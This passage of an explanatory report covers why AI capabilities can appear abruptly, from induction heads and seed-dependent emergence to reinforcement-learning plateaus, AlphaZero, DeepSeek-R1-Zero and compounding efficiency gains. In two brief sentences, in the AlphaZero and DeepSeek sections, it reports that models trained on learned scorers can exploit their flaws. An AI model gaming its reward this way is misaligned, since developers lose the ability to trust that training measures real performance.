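One-layer models never showed the jump, because the two heads must be in different layers. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could also use the token before the one it matched, one-layer models acquired the skill and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the advantage. For large models, the evidence is a correlation across about 15 checkpoints, so some other change may have produced both the heads and the better predictions.

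### Random timing in language models

Induction heads appeared at about the same point in training in many models, but the timing of other skills varies much more. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ten seeds of each, with 154 checkpoints per run, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

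Each test was a single piece of text with one correct next token. In the copying test, the text was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. In the other tests, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out who receives an object in a sentence about John and Mary. A skill counted as present once the model gave the correct token a higher probability than any other.

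Models with the same size, data and training recipe acquired the copying skill at very different times depending on the random seed. Some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million, and larger models acquired each of the skills earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. Probability is a continuous measure, so the choice of score did not create this jump. However, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so a climb that took most of that interval would look just as abrupt.

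To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had a skill with the one just before it. They ran the test text through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same text through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the copying test, one of these heads had learned to draw on the previous token and another on the matching place in the first string, much as in an induction circuit.

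The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information when it received it, but it lacked the attention pattern needed to fetch it. The size of the effect is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for raising the probability of that same answer. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for two different copying texts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads picked at random. That overlap is too large to be a coincidence, but much smaller than one fixed circuit would produce.

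The skill also appeared at different times for different texts within the same task. A benchmark that averages over hundreds of questions would show these separate jumps as a more gradual rise.

### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

Because nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, Baherwani and colleagues built two puzzles for which they did know it. In one, which was similar to the parity puzzle, a small transformer read 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether its own set of three input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in steps, and each step came when the model learned to solve one output bit. In the step that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads switched at the same time from attending almost evenly to the whole input to concentrating on the right bits.

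An attention pattern is sparse if only a few of the available tokens matter. The sparsest and densest patterns were easy to learn. There are 16 ways to choose one relevant bit out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. Puzzles were hardest when about half the bits mattered. With 32 bits, the transformers solved almost no puzzles in 10,000 steps except those at the two extremes.

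Plateaus also last longer when the text is longer. In the second puzzle, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Widening the row left this rule unchanged but lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every width they tried, so for this puzzle, at least, the difficulty lay in learning which cells to attend to.

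Adding attention heads helped more than making each head bigger. The team's plain-language account, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), compares heads to lottery tickets, each with a chance of finding the right pattern, which would explain why large models learn sooner and more reliably. The comparison may exaggerate the role of luck, since Barak and colleagues found that widening a network speeds up learning much less than adding independent random searches would. Having more candidates may also weaken the early signal that training has to amplify.

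The plateau also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through a learned table of weights instead of attention, solved the bit puzzle about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the puzzle with rows of cells. Changing the architecture might therefore bring some jumps forward and delay others.

### Success or failure by seed

If chance determines when a skill appears, it can also determine whether a finished model has it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between.

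This can make a gradual change look like a leap. In the invented example below, a successful run scores 80% and a failed run scores 5%. Only the chance of success changes with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% | 80% |

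A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump between sizes 2 and 3. With other seeds, the jump could come earlier or later. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in real data: the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more evenly. A few changes with size were themselves abrupt. Single-layer networks never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were, and the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had enough layers. But this minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

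The researchers still found two clusters when they replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of the answer. The gap between knowing and not knowing the method was therefore not an artifact of exact scoring.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch was too expensive, so researchers took the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce a valid answer option. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The version with 1.5 billion parameters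 reached that level in all 80 runs with only 10% exam questions. The jump was mainly in the ability to answer in the required format, which is a modest skill, and the models had already completed most of their training before the experiment. Across the same seeds, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If skills appear abruptly, it may seem odd that the pretraining loss usually falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the curve is the sum of a huge number of small jumps. In their model, knowledge consists of indivisible units, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful units first, and usefulness falls off according to a power law:

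$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here p is the share of predictions that need the unit ranked k, L is the loss after a network has learned the first n units, and α sets how quickly usefulness declines.

Take α = 1, so the tenth skill is a hundred times rarer than the first. Suppose a missing skill adds 2 points to the loss on each token that needs it.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Avoidable loss |
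|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.116 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.059 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.030 |
| 80 | 0.76% | 0.015 |
| 160 | 0.38% | 0.008 |

Each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the avoidable loss, so plotting loss against skills on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The 101st skill matters for only 0.006% of tokens. Learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.0001, which is far too little to notice, but the model would go from failing to passing a test of that skill alone. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, learning the 100th takes a hundred times as much text as learning the tenth.

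Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity puzzles at once, some much more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

Real text fits the model less neatly. In Pythia models of increasing size, loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, as most inherited traits depend on many genes. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still applies the idea to training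 on limited text, where repeating the same documents supplies no new rare skills.

If the model is even roughly right, a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden changes in particular skills. A smooth curve does limit how much can change at once. The loss itself would jump only if a network suddenly acquired a skill needed to predict a large share of text, such as the one induction heads provide, or very many skills at the same time.

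### Evidence from larger training runs

Most of these experiments used small networks, simple tasks or both, and grokking may be uncommon elsewhere. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual set-up. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes transformers that memorised their arithmetic examples and never generalised to a held-out case, however long training went on. Networks can also learn abruptly without memorising first. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks that saw each example only once did badly on both seen and unseen problems, gradually built up useful internal features, and then suddenly mastered the whole task.

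In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) made the most direct attempt to look for delayed generalisation in language models of practical size. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that reads most of its training text about once, and found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise. The model's loss settled at a low level at different times for different groups of text. Its performance on related test questions improved later, after a longer delay for harder material. During the delay, the internal routes the model used to process similar texts became more alike.

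This is weak evidence for sudden jumps. Ten checkpoints are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise that lasts a tenth of the run. Li and colleagues also sorted test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly, and any group of questions chosen that way will show a steep rise at that point. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not account for the results.

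Muckatira and colleagues avoided fine-tuning but had to work with much smaller models, of 35 to 130 million parameters. They tested whether a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and compared sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with sentences whose key phrase had not. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, the model became good at the familiar phrases before the new ones, while the sixth showed no delay. Because they had chosen patterns that models learn neither too early nor too late, the result shows that such delays occur in pretraining but not how common they are.

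Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models above a billion parameters or to more sophisticated skills. Finding out would require many seeds and closely spaced checkpoints at a size where even one run is expensive. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treats sudden and gradual change as compatible, since a skill can appear abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops slowly. It warns developers that if a little more training can add a skill, a reassuring test result from an intermediate checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model.

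## Long plateaus and fast rises in self-play and reinforcement learning

Pretraining shows a network the correct next token every time, but reinforcement learning only rewards a system for its own successful attempts. A system that almost never succeeds therefore has almost nothing to learn from, and its progress stays slow until it succeeds often enough to drive further improvement.

### Why the wait comes first

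The effect appears even with a single task that the system either passes or fails. Let the chance of success be p = σ(θ), where θ is one adjustable number and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward equals p. Policy gradient methods, the standard algorithms for this kind of training, move θ in the direction that raises the average reward. With a learning rate η,

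$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{dp}{d\theta} = \eta\,p(1-p)$$

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When success is rare, the speed of learning shrinks with the square of p. One factor of p arises because the system seldom earns a reward, and the other because the S-curve is nearly flat at the bottom. Learning is about 640 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to reach 50% from a starting chance p₀:

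$$T = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

From a start of 1%, this is about 108 units of 1/η.

| Time (units of 1/η) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 51 | 2% |
| 83 | 5% |
| 95 | 10% |
| 103 | 25% |
| 108 | 50% |
| 113 | 75% |
| 121 | 90% |

The system takes about 95 of the 108 units to reach a 10% success rate, then less than 27 units to go from 10% to 90%. Starting at 0.1% would lengthen the wait to about 1,013 units.

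*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a version with two tasks and compares it with supervised learning, in which training supplies the right answer. Supervised learning removes the first factor of p, because the system no longer has to stumble on the answer before it can learn from it. In the one-task example, going from 1% to 50% would then take 5.6 units instead of 108.

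Schaul and colleagues also found that plateaus get worse when several tasks share weights, since learning one task can reduce performance on the others. With eight competing tasks, the system usually learned the first few together and the rest one at a time. The learning curve looked like a staircase, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer. However, they stress that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, possibly because common engineering practices happen to prevent them.

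The equations describe the average update, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. If a model makes 16 attempts at each question and succeeds on 1% of attempts, it gets at least one success on about 15% of questions. At a success rate of 0.01%, that falls to about one question in 600.

### Ways to shorten the wait

One remedy is to normalise the reward. GRPO, an algorithm that many language-model developers use, has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the rest of the group:

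$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r is the reward and A sets how strongly training encourages or discourages answer i. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when success is rare, so dividing by it magnifies the update. The equation for p becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

and the wait from 1% to 50% falls from 108 units to about 20 at the same learning rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still aims at a higher chance of success, measured on a stretched scale. But if every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

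Partial rewards help because they let the system learn from progress before its first full success. Suppose a task has two independent steps, each with its own θ and a 10% chance of being right at first, so the system initially solves the whole task 1% of the time. It needs about 78 units of time to reach a 50% success rate if only a complete solution earns a point, but about 34 if each correct step earns half a point.

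A curriculum starts with easier tasks that use the same skill as the hard one. Suppose a single parameter θ governs both a hard task, which the system solves 1% of the time, and an easy version, which it solves 50% of the time. After 13 units of practice on the easy version, the system solves that version 90% of the time and the hard task 8% of the time. Another 16 units on the hard task bring its success rate on that task to 50%. The total is 29 units, compared with 108 if the system practises only the hard task. The saving depends entirely on the two tasks sharing a skill.

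A varied set of problems can act as a curriculum without anyone putting them in order. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that could already carry out single steps and had to learn to chain them. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which a program checks each answer. When the model trained only on long chains, the initial learning signal was exponentially weak. When the training set included a range of lengths, skill at each length made the next length learnable.

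Huang and colleagues then trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. The models improved steadily when the gaps in difficulty between problems were small. With large gaps, scores on the longer numbers stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never rose. So whether the same algorithm produces a smooth curve or a jump can depend on which problems the developer includes.

### Self-play

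In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against itself, which gives it an opponent that improves as it does. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
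2. A search explores what could follow, using 1,600 simulations guided by the network. It usually arrives at much stronger moves than the network's first suggestions.
3. The program plays the search's moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the eventual winner.

The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the loop starts again. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the network minimises

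$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's forecast of it, π is the search's probability for each move a, and p is the network's.

The plateau equations suggest why this loop makes rapid progress from random play. Evenly matched players each win about half their games, and p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. The search also supplies a target for every move, so the network learns much as it would in supervised learning. DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), reports that each pass through the loop improved play slightly.

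After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

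Silver and colleagues report that the rating curve rose smoothly throughout the shorter run. Only the match results changed suddenly, as the Elo formula predicts when one player's rating climbs quickly past another's.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | 3,055 |

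Learning without human games explains at most part of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games and hand-designed inputs, was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero added 327 more. In a separate test, the new network design alone added roughly 1,200 points. Without search, the finished network rated about 2,100 points lower (last row).

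### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it passed the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training in chess, the champion program Elmo after less than two hours in shogi, and AlphaGo Lee after eight hours in Go.

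Those times were short because the work ran on many machines at once. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games, so four hours of chess training amounted to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, beat Elmo 90 to 8 with two draws, and won 60 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. *Science* published a fuller study a year later. According to The Next Web (2018), training in that study took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero then won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. That result corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points, although draws between strong chess players compress the scale. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo.

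The self-play loop needs exact rules because the search has to compute the position that follows from every move. It also needs a clear winner because the result of each game is the only outside check on the network's evaluations. Writing an essay or a business plan has no exact rules or clear winner. A developer can train a second network to score the output, but a system trained on flawed scores may learn to exploit the flaws. Success in one game also did not make the network a general player. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

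### When AlphaZero learned chess concepts

A network can learn in bursts even while its rating rises smoothly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and examined checkpoints along the way. They fitted a linear formula to predict a human concept, such as a threat to the queen, from each layer's activity. If the formula was more accurate at a later checkpoint, the network had probably begun to represent something close to that concept.

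| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | It learns most of what pieces are worth |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect its evaluations |
| 25,000–60,000 | It adopts standard openings |
| By 128,000 | Its piece values approach those in chess textbooks |

For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its opening moves almost evenly over all 20 possibilities. Then, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training, it fully adopted the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, as a sensible first move. Around the same time, the combined share of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn the value of pieces before good openings could bring a visible advantage.

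Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reviewed games between successive checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the 32,000-step version handled material soundly, unlike the 16,000-step version, and that the 64,000-step version mainly improved in king safety. The 64,000-step version was about 350 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version. Another 64,000 steps added 120 to 150 points, so the gain per step fell to about a fifth of its level between 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

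The formulas show that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. The timing was fairly stable across runs with different seeds, but it would shift with different training settings. The preferred moves sometimes differed between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs settled on one defence and two on another.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a language model's answer, which gives a clear result much like a win or loss in a board game. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks in January 2025 to train R1-Zero from its base model DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The developers did not use neural networks as judges because they had found that models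 learned to exploit them in large-scale training.

At each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and GRPO compared the answers to each question. Over 10,400 steps, its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. These figures come from the revised report. The first version gave a final average accuracy of 71.0%, which early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeat.

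A higher starting score shortens the plateau. In the simple model above, a task that starts at 15.6% needs less than 9 units to reach 50%, compared with 108 for one that starts at 1%. Pretraining had already taken R1-Zero past most of the plateau, at least on the easier problems.

The steepest change in the run came at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped as a result. Someone who saw only the curve might have mistaken the jump for a spontaneous breakthrough.

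DeepSeek also reports an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while rechecking its work. This is some evidence of a new habit, but a word count is a poor measure of how much the habit improved the answers. The training was narrow, and R1-Zero remained limited in areas such as writing and general question answering.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

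Whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones reliable is still in dispute. The usual test is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

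In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

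Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand. The base model correctly answered 25 of the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. They also found that the base models assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

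This is strong evidence about the models Yue and colleagues tested, most of which started with some chance of success on the training problems, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do in general. They suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might achieve more. Later in 2025, the ProRL project trained for longer and reported gains on tasks where the base model did poorly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, describes continued expansion on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others.

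The most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues came from an experiment on tasks that the starting model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the puzzles and a small programming language for the solutions, so neither could have been in the training data. The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family with 128 attempts at each.

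Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This share rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%. After this warm-up, they rewarded only complete solutions. Their rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

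Training first on easier puzzles also worked, but only with some kinds of puzzle. After practice in matching colour patterns, the model almost completely mastered the target puzzles, which also involved finding patterns, but it did not after practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's score stayed at zero throughout training, even with partial rewards.

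The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,000. Even so, raising that rate to nearly 100% gives users something they did not have before. By the strict definition in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training expands capability only if the new model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so almost no result could meet that standard unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts it is reasonable to allow.

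Research suggests that during reinforcement learning, models often become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts as training went on. Some problems became solvable while others dropped out, so the total could fall despite the gains. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model with a steady 1-in-500 success rate on a problem would solve it in about 40% of such tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that a training method designed to protect rare correct solutions did better mainly by not losing problems the base model could already solve. That study covered only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but it suggests that some of the losses are avoidable.

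*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning at the first few checkpoints and a clear link by the end of training. The researchers interpret these features as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch. However, they selected the features for showing this pattern, and the features strengthened gradually, so they are weak evidence for a sudden new ability.

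*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. As in the 20-step tasks described earlier, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Training on easier problems can make each step more reliable, so the model can go from almost never solving a harder problem to often solving it, even though it could already do every step.

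## Gains that build up unseen and arrive in one model

Outsiders see a developer's progress mainly when it releases a model, so a year of gradual work can reach them in a single day. The gains may come from research not yet applied to any large model, computing power that arrived late, or a better way of using an existing base model.

### Small improvements that multiply

A full-size training run is expensive and takes months, so a developer settles most of the recipe before the run starts. Much of what its researchers discover afterwards can't be used until the next run.

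Researchers often express an improvement as a gain in computing efficiency. A gain of 1.2 times means that the new recipe performs as well as the old one would with 20% more computing power. Independent gains multiply, so ten of them give

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

Suppose a company's researchers find one such gain every two months, so that progress inside the company is steady. If the company trains no large model until it has all ten, its next release performs as though it had been trained with six times the computing power of the last one. If the company also trains it with four times as much computing power, the combined factor is about 25.

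The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models took about 14 times as much computation to train as the smallest and scored 14 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At that rate, a factor of 6.2 would add roughly 10 points, or eight months of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year. The rate may be quite different for today's models.

Gains multiply fully only if they don't overlap. Patel and Han combined training recipes and text collections from different years and found that between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But when two methods fix the same weakness, their combined gain is smaller than the product of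 their separate gains. If overlap cut each of the ten gains above from 1.2 to 1.1, the total would be 2.6 instead of 6.2.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes such a build-up at a company without a huge stock of chips. After improvements had compounded for some time, Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a training run ten times larger, and the resulting model predicted text better than any public open base model.

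### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some improvements do nothing, or even do harm, in small experiments. Suppose the avoidable loss R depends on computing power C, counted in multiples of the smallest experiment, as follows:

$$R_{\text{old}} = C^{-0.10}, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = 1.5\,C^{-0.15}$$

The new method starts out 50% worse but improves faster with scale. The last column of the table shows how much computing power the old method would need to match it, relative to what the new method uses.

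| Computing power | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Value of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.17 times |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 17 times |

A researcher who tests the method at 100 units will probably discard it. A developer who already uses it at 10,000 units and then trains a model 100 times larger gains from both the extra computing power and a method that has become ten times as valuable. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large increase in scale can yield more than smaller runs suggested.

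Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how much algorithmic progress depends on methods that emerge at new scales of training. If a large share does, research would slow down once developers could no longer increase the scale. Davidson leaves open how large that share is.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the benefit of certain methods depends on scale. Patel and Han argue that recipe research was probably valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research removes such obstacles. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, so the measured factor of 3.7 excludes most of this benefit. The benefit of better text may instead shrink with scale, because careful filtering helps a small model, which has little capacity to spare, while a large model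 may do better with more text of lower average quality.

### Computing power that arrives late

Computing power also tends to grow in large steps, because a new data centre adds many chips at once. Suppose a developer normally quadruples the computing power of its largest run every year, but technical problems keep it at the same level for two years. If it then catches up, its next run will use 16 times as much computing power. That is a leap compared with the previous two years, but it only returns the developer to its long-term trend.

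Moving computing power from one stage of training to another can have a similar effect. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, the developer can increase spending on it a hundredfold by doubling the total budget. For another hundredfold increase, the total would have to grow about fiftyfold again. Progress that depends on reinforcement learning can therefore speed up for a while and then slow down, even if the overall budget grows smoothly.

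Large gains do not always need enormous training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less.

### Drawing out what a base model can already support

Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model already has, through prompts, tools, extra reasoning or light training. If people take a year to find the right method, the ability goes unused for that year and then seems to appear suddenly.

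OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much two models with similar pretraining can differ in capability. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article on measuring capabilities. The scores use AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
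| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is nearly 18 months of progress at 15 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 12 points below o3. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are almost equally good at predicting text and score 130, 133 and 140.

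Pretraining loss leaves these gains out because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, without letting the model work through a problem before its prediction is scored. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), one of Pachocki's points is that reasoning in writing does not lower a model's perplexity.

Reasoning can help a great deal on a real task. A model that writes down intermediate results replaces one hard prediction with many easier ones. It can also try a question several times and choose its most common answer. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but the most common answer among a few hundred attempts will almost certainly be right. A model can also use tools, such as writing a program to do long multiplication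 if it is bad at it. OpenAI trained o3 to work out when and how to use its tools.

We can't attribute the whole 22-point gap to elicitation, because o3 went through far more reinforcement learning than "light training" suggests. Equal loss is compatible with either of two effects of that training. If it mainly made existing methods reliable, the gap shows how much of GPT-4o's potential had gone unused. If it taught new methods, part of the gap is new ability.

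### The ARC-AGI result of December 2024

The best-known jump from this period is o3's score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. On 20 December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that a preview version of o3 had scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computing power, it reached 87.5%.

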